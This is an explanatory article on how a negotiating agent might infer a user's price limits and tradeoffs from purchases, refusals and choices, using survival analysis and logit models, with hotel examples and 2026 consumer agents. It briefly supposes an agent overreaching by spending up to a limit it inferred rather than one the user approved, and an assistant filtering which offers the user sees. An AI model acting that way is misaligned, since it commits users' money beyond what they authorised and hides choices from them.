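# Inferring a user's negotiation preferences from past purchases and choices

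## What a negotiating agent must know and what records it can learn from

A negotiating agent is a program that bargains or shops for a user, also called its principal. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s, and as of late 2026 Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all offer consumer agents that watch prices, shop or pay. To bargain well, an agent needs to know the most the user would pay, what they would give up for a lower price, and what they would do if the deal fell through. People seldom write these things down, but the agent can ask about them or try to infer them from what the user has already bought, refused, bid and agreed to. Inference spares the user the questions, but the agent then acts on figures the user may never have seen.

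### A small negotiation

Suppose a used camera is worth $400 to a user if it arrives in a week. That $400 is their willingness to pay, meaning the camera's value to them in money before they consider cheaper alternatives. A shop sells the same model in the same condition for $330, also with delivery in a week. The shop is the user's outside option, meaning what they get if the agent fails to reach a deal with a private seller. The user therefore has no reason to pay the private seller more than $330 for the same delivery. That makes $330 their reservation price, the worst price they would accept given their alternatives (the highest for a buyer, the lowest for a seller). An agent that used $400 as its limit could agree to pay $395, leaving the user $65 worse off than if they had bought from the shop.

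Price is rarely the only term. Say the user would pay $15 extra to have the camera tomorrow. That is a tradeoff, the amount of one term they would give up for another, and it lets the agent score any deal with a simple utility function, a formula for how much the user would like each possible outcome:

score = 400 − price, plus 15 if the camera arrives tomorrow

The shop scores 70, so the agent should accept nothing below 70. The seller opens at $360 for delivery tomorrow, which scores 55, and the agent declines. It can then counter with a choice of $315 in a week or $330 tomorrow. Both score 85, so the user doesn't mind which one the seller takes, but the seller may well prefer one. The seller comes back with $332 in a week, which scores 68, or $340 tomorrow, which scores 75. Only the $340 offer is better than the shop, even though it is more expensive. An agent with only a flat price limit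 of $330 would have turned down both.

If the shop cuts its price to $320, the outside option scores 80 and the agent should reject both of the seller's offers. If the shop instead sells out and no other seller turns up, the alternative is no camera, which scores zero, and the limit rises to $400 for delivery in a week and $415 for delivery tomorrow. The user's tastes are the same in both cases. A reservation price depends partly on the market on a given day, and any attempt to infer it from past behaviour has to account for that. Preference drift, a change over time in what the user wants or would pay, is an additional problem.

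The formula also leaves out influences on people's choices that a receipt doesn't record. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, a 2017 review of why autonomous negotiators were hardly used outside the laboratory, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues cite psychological research that finds four kinds of feeling affect people's willingness to accept an agreement. Only one concerns the material terms, while the others concern the self (whether the person lost face), the process (whether the other side listened) and the relationship. They also note that people can reverse their preference between the same two outcomes depending on whether the outcomes are framed as losses or gains.

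### Asking and watching

Baarslag and colleagues observe that work on negotiation agents, including the entrants in the field's annual competition, often takes the user's preferences as given and concentrates on strategy. Someone still has to supply the values that describe those preferences, such as the 400, the 15 and the 330.

Active elicitation, or asking the user questions, is the obvious method, but it is limited by the user's patience. The review warns of "elicitation fatigue," since users are often unwilling or unable to engage with a negotiation system at length, especially on subjects like the privacy terms of a household device. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, its executives raised a related concern. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they said that requests to approve every small action can lead people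 to approve by reflex. This is arguably worse than a tired user not answering, because a missing answer is visible but a reflexive approval looks the same as a considered one.

Passive elicitation means learning preferences from recorded behaviour instead of asking the user. Its main motive is to avoid user fatigue. The 2017 review still recommends asking questions, but fewer of them and later. In its approach, the agent picks the most informative question at the most relevant moment, during the negotiation if necessary, and judges each candidate question by its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting. On this view, passive and active methods work well together, since a good reading of the records shows which questions are still worth asking.

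The limits that the two methods produce differ in authority, even when the numbers are the same. An inferred limit is a reservation price or other boundary that the agent has estimated from the user's behaviour, while an approved limit is one that the user has seen and accepted as binding on the agent. If an inferred limit is too high and the agent spends up to it, the agent overreaches by committing the user further than the user would have allowed it to without asking first.

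### What the records can show

An agent with access to someone's accounts may hold quite a mixture of evidence.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Purchase | The user would pay at least this much, for this item, on that day |
| Refusal (the user saw an offer and declined it) | The offer was not good enough; if price was the reason, the limit lay below it |
| Abandoned cart | Interest in the item, and perhaps a total that came out too high at checkout; distraction produces the same record |
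| Bid | A price the user was ready to pay at that moment, whether or not they won |
| Earlier deal | Which terms the user gave way on and which they held, mixed up with how hard the other side bargained |
| Return | The purchase disappointed, so its price is weaker evidence of what the item is worth to the user |
| Chat memory | Reasons, budgets and dislikes in the user's own words, which no transaction contains |

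Hardly any of these rows contains a reservation price. Somebody who buys a kettle for $40 might have been willing to pay $41 or $90. Statisticians call this a censored observation because it shows only that a quantity lies above or below some value. A purchase shows that the buyer's reservation price is at least the price paid, and a refusal over price shows that it is below the price offered. With enough of both, the agent can bracket it.

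To learn how a user makes tradeoffs, an analyst needs records of the options the user passed over as well as the ones they took. With these, the analyst can fit a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how likely a person is to pick each option given the options' features. The analyst can learn little from one choice of next-day delivery at $8 over free delivery in a week, but with thirty such choices at different fees, they can start to estimate how much the user would pay for faster delivery. Receipts alone aren't enough for this because they omit the options the user turned down.

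Unlike the other records, chat memory may contain a plain statement such as "I never pay more than $150 for a hotel". This looks like an approved limit, but the user may have said it in passing, about another city, without intending it to be binding.

### Two early designs

Both ways of getting a limit appeared early. In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes describe a web marketplace they prototyped at the MIT Media Lab in the mid-1990s, with playing cards as the test goods. A seller filled in a form with a description of the item, a date to sell it by, a desired price and a lowest acceptable price. Buyers filled in a similar form, with a highest acceptable price instead of a lowest. The users' agents then found each other and haggled.

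The agents were simple, and their designers said so: they used no machine learning. A selling agent started at the desired price and lowered it over time so as to reach the lowest acceptable price at the deadline. With the linear setting, the asking price after a time t out of a total T is

asking price = desired − (desired − lowest) × t/T

so a seller who hopes for $100, would take $70 and has ten days will be asking $85 on day five. Users could choose a quadratic or cubic curve instead, which altered the timing of the concessions and left the end points alone. On each turn the agent approached one potential buyer, trying those it had not yet contacted first and then whoever had last named the highest price.

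Kasbah's limit was an approved limit because the user typed it in. The user could change it at any time and could tick a box that required their approval before the agent closed a deal. The form did not ask for an outside option, so the limit did not adjust on its own when the market changed. Chavez and Maes dealt with this by having each agent keep a log of its conversations, with every offer and reply. A seller who saw in the log that bids were far below the floor could lower it. The log helped the user learn about the market but gave the agent no new information about the user.

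A shopping agent from 2001 instead traced the user's behaviour on the Web, mapped it to a set of preference parameters, and used those to generate a negotiation model for that user, which it could update as the behaviour changed. It bargained using a sequential decision model that drew on game theory and public information. The user fills in no form, so this approach depends heavily on the mapping. Looking at a page is not accepting a price, yet the mapping must turn clicks into an estimate of how much the user cares about cost. If that estimate is wrong, the user has no typed number to correct.

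### Where consumer agents get their limits in late 2026

The products now on sale mostly resemble Kasbah. Google lets a shopper set a target price for an item and notifies them when the price reaches it. The company's Agentic checkout buys the item only after the shopper has reviewed the merchant, address and total and tapped a button. If the price rises after that tap, the purchase does not go through. The target excludes shipping and tax, so the real ceiling is the total the shopper confirms. Google may also use a shopper's past activity to choose products for price-drop alerts, but the shopper still decides the price.

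Amazon goes further towards letting the agent act alone. Amazon (2026) lists auto-buy among the features of Alexa for Shopping, the assistant it called Rufus until May. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested auto-buy under the Rufus name, the shopper could ask for dumbbells "when the price falls to $25" or headphones at 30% off, tick a box to confirm, and cancel within 24 hours of the order. A request stays active for six months, Chain Store Age reports, and the assistant pays with the default card. Typed limits can therefore go stale too, since a limit entered in June can trigger a purchase in December. A percentage discount also limits spending less strictly than a dollar figure, because it depends on the seller's starting price.

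OpenAI's agents, called dots, gained a means of payment on 13 November 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase, and the user sees the items and the total before approving. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company eventually wants users to delegate whole purchases by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, describes dots that learn what matters to the user and look out for apartments that match the user's "budget and preferences". It is less clear where that budget comes from, since it could be a number the user gave or one the dot worked out.

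Meta's Muse is the only one of these agents whose maker explicitly says it can negotiate for people. *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives selling a car for more and lowering a bill as examples. It also says that Muse remembers details a person mentioned only once and checks with the person before making a purchase. The announcement doesn't mention a price ceiling, either typed or inferred.

None of the four companies has published a description of an agent that sets its own price ceiling from a user's history. An assistant that remembers past purchases could still use them to decide which offers to show, and the user would then approve the final total without knowing which offers it had left out.

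The approval screens also produce a new and rather good kind of record. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval in ChatGPT Wallet records what the user allowed the agent to buy. If a company also recorded the purchases that users turned down at that screen, each refusal would clearly show the item, the total and the user's answer, which is much more than an abandoned cart shows.

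### Five hotel records

A small set of records is enough to show most of the difficulties. One guest has looked at five comparable hotel rooms, in this order:

| Record | Price per night | What the guest did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 | Booked |
| 2 | $160 | Declined |
| 3 | $125 | Booked |
| 4 | $150 | Declined |
| 5 | $140 | Booked, on a trip the employer paid for |

The guest's agent now has to negotiate a rate for another comparable room, and the guest has never told it a limit. Every booking in the table was priced below every refusal, but the agent can't infer a limit from these prices alone because the table omits the guest's outside options. The guest may have declined $150 because it was too much for any room, or because the hotel next door had one for $130. On a night when the hotel next door is full, the guest's limit would be below $150 in the first case but could be $150 or more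 in the second.

Record 5 is a problem for a different reason, because the guest chose the $140 room but their employer paid for it. A booking system would store this booking in the same format as the other two, quite possibly without the note about the employer. Including Record 5 raises the highest price the guest has accepted from $125, the most they have ever paid out of their own pocket, to $140.

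## How purchases and refusals bound a price limit

Excluding the room the employer paid for, the guest's history consists of bookings at $110 and $125 and refusals at $150 and $160. Suppose for now that the guest has one fixed limit for a room like this and books whenever the price is at or below it. Each booking then sets a floor for the limit, and each refusal sets a ceiling.

Together, the four records give

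$125 ≤ limit < $150

Only the $125 booking and the $150 refusal bound the guest's limit. The $110 booking and the $160 refusal add no information, because the guest has also booked at a higher price and refused a lower one. Fifty more bookings at around $115 wouldn't narrow the interval between $125 and $150. It narrows only when the guest responds to an offer priced inside it.

The records give no reason to prefer one figure between $125 and $150 over another. The limit could be $126, in which case an agent that agreed to pay $137, just under the midpoint of $137.50, would exceed it by $11. An agent that stops at $125 avoids that risk but may lose rooms the guest would gladly have taken at $135.

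### Histories with no refusals

Most purchase histories would supply only the lower end of this interval. *Using survival prediction techniques to learn consumer-specific reservation price distributions* (Jin, Haider and colleagues, 2021) points out that essentially all transaction datasets list what people bought and omit the offers they declined. A declined offer leaves no record unless somebody logs it. Many websites do, for advertising, but an agent that reads its user's receipts and card statements won't see those logs. Jin and colleagues considered a dataset of charity appeals from a 1998 data-mining competition that included people who gave nothing, but they couldn't use it because a person who gives nothing has turned down every amount, which leaves no price to serve as an upper bound.

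If the hotel guest's two refusals are missing, the agent knows only that the limit is at least $125. A limit of $126 fits the bookings perfectly, and so does one of $5,000. A statistician who tries to fit a distribution of limits to the bookings runs into the same trouble. The probability of the bookings is

P(limit ≥ 110) × P(limit ≥ 125)

if the guest's limit can vary independently from one trip to the next. This reaches its maximum of 1 for any distribution that lies entirely above $125, however far above. Any ceiling that comes out of such a calculation comes from an assumption.

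Auction sellers face the reverse problem. A reserve is the lowest bid a seller will accept, and *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) explains that bidders' values below the lowest reserve in the seller's records stay hidden "even with unlimited data". A seller who is still running auctions can lower the reserve and see what bids come in. Similarly, an agent could occasionally show its user a more expensive room and note the response, though that is close to asking the user a question.

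Retailers have long tried to estimate how many customers leave without buying, because sales records omit these refusals. Ten sales in an afternoon could come from ten visitors who all bought something or from a hundred visitors, ninety of whom left with nothing. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier result that, in a standard choice model, an analyst who doesn't know how many customers arrived cannot infer from the times of the sales how attractive it was to buy nothing. The same problem arises with one person, whose two hotel bookings in a year might come from two searches or twenty.

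According to *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026), researchers have tried estimating the missing refusals as hidden counts alongside people's preferences, bringing in outside data such as market shares, and filling in the lost demand by solving an optimisation problem. *Learning Consumer Preferences from Bundle Sales Data* (2022), an example of the hidden-count approach, assumes that customers' valuations follow a bell curve and calculates the chance that a customer drawn from it would find nothing worth buying. It then simulates the missing customers with valuations too low for them to buy anything, fits the curve again and repeats. This is reasonable for a shop with thousands of customers, but much less reliable for one person's price limit, because the simulated refusals get their values from the assumed curve. The sales data in *Demand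 Transfer Estimation at Scale via Restricted Logit Modeling* (2026) contain no refusals, so the paper estimates only how demand moves from one product to another.

A personal agent could keep its own log of the offers it showed and what the user did about each, but it would still have to decide what counts as a refusal. Jin and colleagues count an item as refused if someone puts it in a shopping cart or on a wish list and doesn't buy it. That seems like too broad a definition, since people use wish lists for things they mean to buy later.

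### The hotel next door

Even a clear refusal may bound only a guest's reservation price for that day, not their willingness to pay, which is what the room is worth to them. If an equally good room cost $130 next door on the night the guest declined $150, their reservation price was at most $130, and they would have declined $150 whether the room was worth $140 or $400 to them.

The bound fails once the alternative is gone. Suppose a room is worth $200 to the guest, the hotel next door is full, and the cheapest similar room elsewhere costs $190. An agent that still refuses to pay $150 could turn down a room at $155 and leave the guest paying $35 more for an equivalent one.

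Bookings are more reliable evidence than refusals. A guest who paid $125 of their own money valued the room at $125 or more, whatever nearby hotels were charging. So a purchase always gives a floor for willingness to pay, while a refusal gives a ceiling only if the alternatives cost at least as much as the offer the guest declined. But tonight's reservation price can be lower than the floor for willingness to pay. If the hotel next door has an equally good room tonight for $115, the agent should pay no more than $115, which is below the whole interval from $125 to $150. Both ends of that interval apply to tonight's reservation price only if tonight's alternatives are similar to those on the nights in the records.

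The alternative can also be buying the same room later. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) models a shop that changes its price from day to day and has customers who are willing to wait. Some customers who arrive on a high-price day leave and come back when the price falls. In the model, everyone who values the product above the lowest price eventually buys it, so a customer who declines today may value it at more than today's price. Price alerts and auto-buy features make waiting easier, which makes refusals harder to interpret.

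To reuse a refusal, an agent therefore needs to store the prices of the alternatives with it. For old records, it could try to look up what nearby hotels were charging at the time. Without that information, $150 is a ceiling only for nights when the guest has similar options.

### A limit that varies

The assumption of a fixed limit can fail too. If the guest had also booked a room at $155, no single limit could explain both that booking and the refusal at $150. Different alternatives on the two occasions might explain the choices, but people can also be inconsistent or unsure what they want.

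Jin and colleagues allow for this by treating the reservation price as a random variable, a quantity that can take different values with different probabilities. In their model, a person who receives an offer draws a limit from a distribution that depends on their characteristics, and buys if the price is no higher than that limit. The chance that they buy at a price v is the purchase probability function:

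PPF(v) = P(limit ≥ v) = 1 − F(v)

F(v) is the probability that the limit falls below v, so the probability that the person buys at price v is 1 − F(v). This probability is close to 1 for very low prices and falls towards 0 as the price rises. Economists have used "reservation price" for three different prices: the highest at which the person is certain to buy, the one at which they are as likely to buy as not, and the lowest at which they are certain to refuse. The difference between these could be a lot of money for an agent with authority to spend.

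The hotel records look different in this light. Suppose the guest's limit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, so that on about two trips in three it is within $10 of its average. If the average is $137.50, the probability of getting all four responses is

0.997 × 0.894 × 0.894 × 0.988 ≈ 0.79

If the average is $120, which lies outside the interval, the probability of these records is about 0.26. That average fits about a third as well, so the agent can't rule it out. The agent also can't learn the standard deviation from these records, because if the limit hardly varies, every average well inside the interval fits almost perfectly. To learn more, the agent needs more records of this guest or data about other people.

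### Methods from survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse. Researchers often know that time only partially. If a patient is still well when the study ends, any relapse must come later, and the observation is right-censored. If a patient's first examination, six months in, shows that they have already relapsed, the relapse came earlier, and the observation is left-censored. Jin and colleagues noticed that purchases and refusals have the same structure, with price in place of time.

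| Survival analysis | Price limits |
|---|---|
| Time of relapse | Reservation price |
| Chance of still being well at a given time | Chance of buying at a given price |
| Patient still well at the last check (right-censored) | Purchase |
| Patient already relapsed at the first check (left-censored) | Refusal |
| Exact date of relapse, which is available for some patients | Exact limit, which no purchase or refusal reveals |

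The last row makes the pricing problem harder because it leaves so little information. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2020) illustrates this. An analyst can tell which of two customers values a product more only if one refused it at a lower price than the other paid. If both bought it or both refused it, the analyst can't rank them.

Jin and colleagues compared four survival models, which differ mainly in how they let personal characteristics affect the curve.

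The Kaplan-Meier estimator ignores personal characteristics and produces one curve for everybody. Its usual form needs some exact event times, so the researchers used Bruce Turnbull's variant, which does not. It starts from a provisional curve, spreads each record over the prices it allows, recalculates the curve, and repeats until the curve settles. For the four hotel records, Turnbull's method puts all the probability between $125 and $150 but does not determine where in that range it belongs.

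The Cox proportional hazards model describes the rate at which people who are still willing to buy drop out as the price rises. A person's characteristics multiply this rate by the same factor at every price. If the factor is 2, the person's chance of buying is the square of the baseline chance, so 50% at $4 becomes 25%. Because the factor is constant, two people's curves of purchase probability against price can never cross. The model therefore cannot represent one shopper who always buys at $3 and never at $5 alongside another who buys about half the time at both prices.

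In the accelerated failure time model, characteristics stretch or shrink the price scale itself:

log(limit) = weighted sum of characteristics + random error

If a characteristic adds 0.2 to the sum, each of the person's possible limits rises by about 22%. The researchers used a log-normal version, so the logarithm of the limit follows a bell curve.

Multi-task logistic regression makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the probability curve. It divides the price range into intervals and, at each boundary, estimates the probability that the person's limit lies below it. It fits these estimates together under the condition that a limit below $3 must also be below $4. In the medical version, Jin and colleagues call this the "No Zombie" rule, because a patient who has died cannot be alive at a later date. Curves for different people can have different shapes and cross.

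### A test with chocolate bars

Jin and colleagues had no suitable dataset, so they ran an online survey about four chocolate bars, from Lindt, Godiva, Valrhona and Hershey's. They received 1,080 responses and kept the 722 that passed their checks for attention and consistency. With four bars per person, that gave 2,888 cases, along with 41 features describing each person's circumstances and tastes.

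The participants stated the highest price they would pay for each chocolate bar but didn't buy any. The researchers simulated the purchases afterwards by drawing a random price for each person and bar. They recorded a purchase if the price was no higher than the stated limit and a refusal otherwise. The models learned from these simulated responses and never saw the stated limits, which the researchers kept for scoring. The study therefore tests whether the models can recover limits from censored data, not whether they can predict real shopping.

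The simulation also removed most of the difficulties that a hotel agent would face. Every refusal was about price, no other shop was selling the same bar for less, and nobody could wait for a sale. Besides behaviour, the models could use survey answers that made the task easier. One question asked for the most the person would pay for any 100-gram chocolate, and another asked how much they usually spent on chocolate per shopping trip. Both were among the few questions that the researchers' preliminary screening found relevant.

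The researchers trained each model on nine tenths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. When they used the middle of each predicted distribution as a point estimate, the three personalised models came significantly closer to the stated limits than Turnbull's single curve did. They also beat a baseline that gave everyone the median of the training participants' true limits. The three models were also better than the single curve at predicting whether a person would accept a given offer. None of the three significantly outperformed the others on either measure.

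The models did differ on profit. The researchers had each model choose the price with the highest expected profit, (v − cost) × PPF(v), for each person, and compared the result with charging everyone the median stated limit. The Cox and multi-task models earned significantly more than the fixed price at all the production costs tried except those between 30% and 55% of that price. The accelerated failure time model did worse than the fixed price whenever costs were below 70% of it, even though it had matched the other two models on error and classification. A plausible reason is that the point estimates use only the middle of the distribution, while the best price depends on the whole curve. An agent that negotiates near the top of what its user would pay also depends on the upper part of the curve.

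Jin's 2015 master's thesis, *Using Survival Prediction Techniques to Learn Consumer-Specific Reservation Price Distributions*, gives figures for the size of the errors from an earlier analysis of the same survey. Jin fitted a separate model to each bar, whereas the 2021 paper trained the personalised models on all four bars together.

| 2015 analysis | Lindt | Godiva | Valrhona | Hershey's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
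| Mean stated limit | $3.88 | $4.84 | $2.94 | $1.48 |
| Average error: Turnbull's single curve | $2.03 | $2.34 | $1.63 | $0.88 |
| Average error: Cox | $1.71 | $2.15 | $1.45 | $0.73 |
| Average error: accelerated failure time | $1.36 | $2.03 | $1.37 | $0.68 |
| Average error: multi-task | $1.23 | $1.79 | $1.25 | $0.60 |
| Average error: median of true limits | $1.40 | $2.14 | $1.54 | $0.72 |
| Responses predicted correctly: multi-task | 81% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
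| Responses predicted correctly: always guessing the commoner one | 53% | 50% | 53% | 54% |

The multi-task model ranked first on every measure in 2015, but its lead on error and classification was no longer significant in 2021, so the ranking deserves little weight. The errors are more informative. Even the best model was off by an average of about a third to two fifths of the mean limit. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for hotels, but if it held, a limit of around $137 would come with an average error of $43 to $58. The guest's own four records give an interval only $25 wide. A few of the user's responses to prices near the limit may well be more useful than a model trained on hundreds of other people, provided the agent knows what else was on offer at the time.

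### Real purchases and refusals

Studies of real customers avoid the artificial purchases but have no stated limits to check the estimates against. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) worked with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which in 2015 showed each of 7,867 prospective business customers a monthly price chosen at random from ten. At $19, 36% subscribed, compared with 24% at $99 and 11% at $399, the highest price. Random assignment helps separate the effect of price from that of demand, which is otherwise hard because sellers ordinarily charge more when demand is strong.

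Each business saw only one price, so the researchers used the details businesses had entered when registering, such as their location and the type of job they were advertising, to infer how they differed. They then calculated the most profitable price for each business. These prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter were above $399. Many businesses in the experiment refused the price they saw, but none of the refused prices were above $399, so the data set no upper limit on what the keenest customers would pay. ZipRecruiter's managers capped the prices at $499.

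The model correctly predicted the responses of 76.9% of the businesses held back for testing. Predicting a refusal every time would have done about as well, because only about 23% of businesses subscribed, averaged across the ten prices. A second experiment with new customers supported the model's predictions of average behaviour, as it predicted that 14% would subscribe at personalised prices and 15% did. A seller can tolerate mistakes about individual customers if they cancel out, but an agent with a single user can't average out its mistakes across customers.

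Repeated observations of the same people are more useful to such an agent. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) draws such observations from 1.9 million ride requests by 113,916 customers of Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. For each request, a few nearby drivers submitted bids, and the customer saw the prices and waiting times, then accepted one bid or declined them all. About 61% of requests became rides.

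Buchholz and colleagues gave each rider an individual sensitivity to price and assumed that these sensitivities follow a bell curve across the population. In this kind of model, a rider's estimate stays close to the average when there are few requests and depends more on the rider's own choices as requests accumulate. The researchers could not see whether people who declined every bid took a tram, found another taxi or stayed at home. They set the value of these alternatives to zero and let the appeal of a Liftago ride vary with conditions such as rainfall and the availability of public transport. This is sensible, but the estimates describe people who had the alternatives available in Prague from 2016 to 2018.

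Buchholz and colleagues also caution that credible estimates for a single consumer require a lot of data about that consumer. The riders they studied averaged about 17 requests each. A guest who looks for a hotel room four times a year would take more than four years to reach that number.

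## How choices between products reveal tradeoffs

A price limit is enough when every room comes with the same terms. But suppose a hotel offers the guest's agent a room for $128 with no refund, or the same room for $139 with free cancellation. Both prices fall between the $125 the guest has paid and the $150 they have refused, so the agent can't tell from those bounds which offer is better. It needs to know how much free cancellation is worth to this guest, which it can estimate from the guest's past choices between rooms that differed in both price and cancellation terms.

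### The logit model

The usual tool is a random utility model, a kind of discrete choice model. It assumes that a person picks whichever option has the highest utility for them, but that an analyst can calculate only part of that utility from the features on record. The rest, which might come from a nice photograph or the guest's mood that day, enters the model as a random number:

utility = v + random part

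For a hotel room, the part the analyst can calculate might be

v = a × price + b × (1 if cancellation is free, 0 if it isn't)

The coefficients a and b measure how much each feature matters, and a is negative because people dislike paying. Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, a paper about software for fitting these models, gives the standard result for random parts that follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The probability that the person chooses option j out of J options is then

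P(j) = exp(v_j) / [exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_J)]

The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on work in psychology to develop the logit formula, and that in 1971 he found a way to apply it to travel, including where people in Pittsburgh went and how they got there.

Suppose an analyst has fitted the model to the hotel guest's choices and found a price coefficient of −0.04 per dollar and a coefficient of 0.6 for free cancellation. Free cancellation adds 0.6 to the guest's utility and each extra dollar takes away 0.04, so a price rise of $15 exactly cancels it out:

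value of free cancellation = 0.6 / 0.04 = $15

The same division works for any feature. If each minute of walking from the station had a coefficient of −0.08, the guest would need $2 off the price to accept one more minute.

| Extra cost of the refundable room | Chance that the guest picks it over a non-refundable one |
|---|---|
| $0 | 65% |
| $5 | 60% |
| $15 | 50% |
| $25 | 40% |
| $40 | 27% |

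In the top row, the guest has a 35% chance of choosing the non-refundable room, even though the right to cancel is free and nobody should mind having it. This is possible in the model because two rooms can differ in ways the records don't show, such as the view. When a hotel offers two rates for the identical room, there are no such differences, so the formula overstates how erratic the guest is.

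Either coefficient is hard to interpret alone, because it can be large due to strong preferences or very consistent choices. If both coefficients were ten times as large, free cancellation would still be worth $15, but the guest would be far more predictable. At an extra cost of $10, their chance of taking the refundable room would be 88% instead of 55%. Dividing by the price coefficient removes this ambiguity. Helveston notes that the resulting money values, unlike raw coefficients, can be compared between datasets.

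The logit formula also has a known weakness with near-duplicates. Suppose a guest is equally likely to pick a non-refundable room at $130 or a refundable one at $145, and the booking site adds a second, nearly identical refundable room at $145. The formula gives each of the three rooms a one-third chance, so the non-refundable room drops from 50% to 33%. A real guest would probably still pick the non-refundable room half the time and split the other half between the two refundable rooms. Mixed logit, which lets the coefficients vary from person to person, reduces this problem for a population, but not for any one person whose coefficients are fixed. Hotel searches return many near-duplicates, so it would help for an agent to merge them before fitting a model.

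### Weighing two offers

The agent can use the $15 figure to compare the hotel's two offers. The refundable room at $139 is as good for the guest as a non-refundable one at $124, which is $4 less than the hotel's actual non-refundable price of $128. The agent should take the refundable room, and should switch to the non-refundable one only if the hotel charges more than $15 extra for cancellation.

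The figure also helps in making proposals. If free cancellation costs the hotel about $8 in lost bookings, any surcharge between $8 and $15 leaves both sides better off than a deal without free cancellation.

It also changes the price limit. If the guest's earlier bookings and refusals were all for non-refundable rooms, the limit for a refundable room is $15 higher, between $140 and $165.

The $15 figure is an average over the guest's past trips, so it won't fit every trip. The right to cancel is worth less for a wedding with a firm date than for a meeting that a client may call off. An analyst can add a separate cancellation coefficient for work trips, but estimating each extra coefficient requires data on more choices.

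### What the records must contain

To fit the model, the analyst searches for the coefficients that make the person's actual choices most likely. In practice this means maximising the sum

ln P(option chosen on occasion 1) + ln P(option chosen on occasion 2) + …

The options a person passed over affect what each choice reveals, because they appear in the denominator of the logit formula. Suppose a guest booked a refundable room at $145. If they passed over a similar non-refundable room at $110, they probably either value free cancellation at $35 or more or liked something unrecorded about the more expensive room. If the alternative was a non-refundable room at $150, the room they booked was both cheaper and refundable, so the choice gives almost no information about how they trade price against free cancellation.

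The guest's five records list neither the alternatives nor the cancellation terms, so the agent could not have estimated −0.04 and 0.6 from them. It would need something like saved search pages that showed every room, price and condition the guest saw.

Prices also have to vary separately from the other features. Suppose the guest always books through a site where free cancellation adds exactly $20, and they take it on 9 trips out of 20. Quite different coefficients fit this record:

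| Price coefficient | Cancellation coefficient | Implied value of free cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | $0 |
| −0.04 | 0.6 | $15 |
| −0.10 | 1.8 | $18 |
| −0.20 | 3.8 | $19 |

All four rows predict a 45% chance of choosing the refundable room, so the analyst can't choose between them, even with data from 500 more trips through the same site. A handful of trips with a $5 surcharge would help, because the rows then predict 49%, 60%, 79% and 94%. Choices between two non-refundable rooms at different prices would also help, because they show how the guest reacts to price alone.

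A harder problem arises when price is correlated with a quality missing from the records. Suppose the guest's true coefficients are −0.04 per dollar of price and 0.6 for free cancellation, which makes free cancellation worth 0.6 / 0.04 = $15. Suppose also that more expensive rooms tend to be quieter, but the records omit noise. If each extra dollar buys, on average, quiet worth 50 cents to the guest, a dollar increase in price lowers their utility by a net 0.02. An analyst who leaves room noise out of the model will then estimate a price coefficient of about −0.02 and conclude that free cancellation is worth 0.6 / 0.02 = $30. An agent using that figure might pay $25 extra for free cancellation, $10 more than it is worth to the guest. More records of the same kind would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

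Random prices solve this, as in the ZipRecruiter experiment, but an agent can rarely arrange them. *Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) uses ordinary supermarket data and relies on the weaker condition that a product's price is as good as random after accounting for circumstances such as rival prices and in-store advertising. A hotel agent can do the equivalent by recording as much as possible of what the guest could see when choosing, including photographs and reviews.

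### Dividing by an uncertain number

Even with the right kind of data, a short history leaves the price coefficient uncertain, which is a problem because the agent has to divide by it. Suppose the estimate of −0.04 has a standard error of 0.02. It is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0792 to −0.0008. If the cancellation coefficient is exactly 0.6, free cancellation could be worth anything from about $8 to $750.

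Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, show that the standard error of such a ratio is, strictly speaking, undefined, because the price coefficient might be arbitrarily close to zero. In their simulation, the true ratio of the two averages is 1 and both coefficients are barely significant. The standard deviation of the ratio is 0.82 with 100 random draws, but about 12,770 with 100 million. The median settles at 0.97, so it is a much safer summary than the mean.

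Carson and Czajkowski write the size of the price coefficient as exp(d) and estimate d, which forces the coefficient to have the right sign. In two real datasets, this made little difference with the full samples but substantially narrowed the confidence interval in a much smaller sample. They add that the estimated value can still be enormous if the person hardly responds to price. An agent with spending authority has good reason to ask the user when it gets an estimate like that.

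Another option is to rewrite the model so that the dollar value is itself one of the quantities to estimate:

v = 0.04 × (15 × free cancellation − price)

For a single guest, this is the same model as before, with the $15 now stated directly. The two versions differ when an analyst describes how tastes vary across many people. Helveston fitted both to data on yogurt purchases and let the price coefficient follow a bell curve across shoppers. In the ordinary version, the variance of what shoppers would pay for one brand grew roughly a hundredfold, because some simulated shoppers had price coefficients near zero. In the dollar version, the variance barely changed. The ordinary version has sometimes fitted choices better in other studies, so the reason to work in dollars is to get the believable values a negotiating agent needs.

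### Borrowing from other people

One guest will seldom make enough choices to estimate several coefficients precisely, so hierarchical Bayes models also use other people's choices. They combine a choice model that has separate coefficients for each person with a second model of how those coefficients vary across the population. As Allenby and Rossi explain in *Hierarchical Bayes*, the estimate for one person draws on both their own responses and the distribution of everyone's responses. The Prague taxi study used this method to estimate riders' sensitivity to price.

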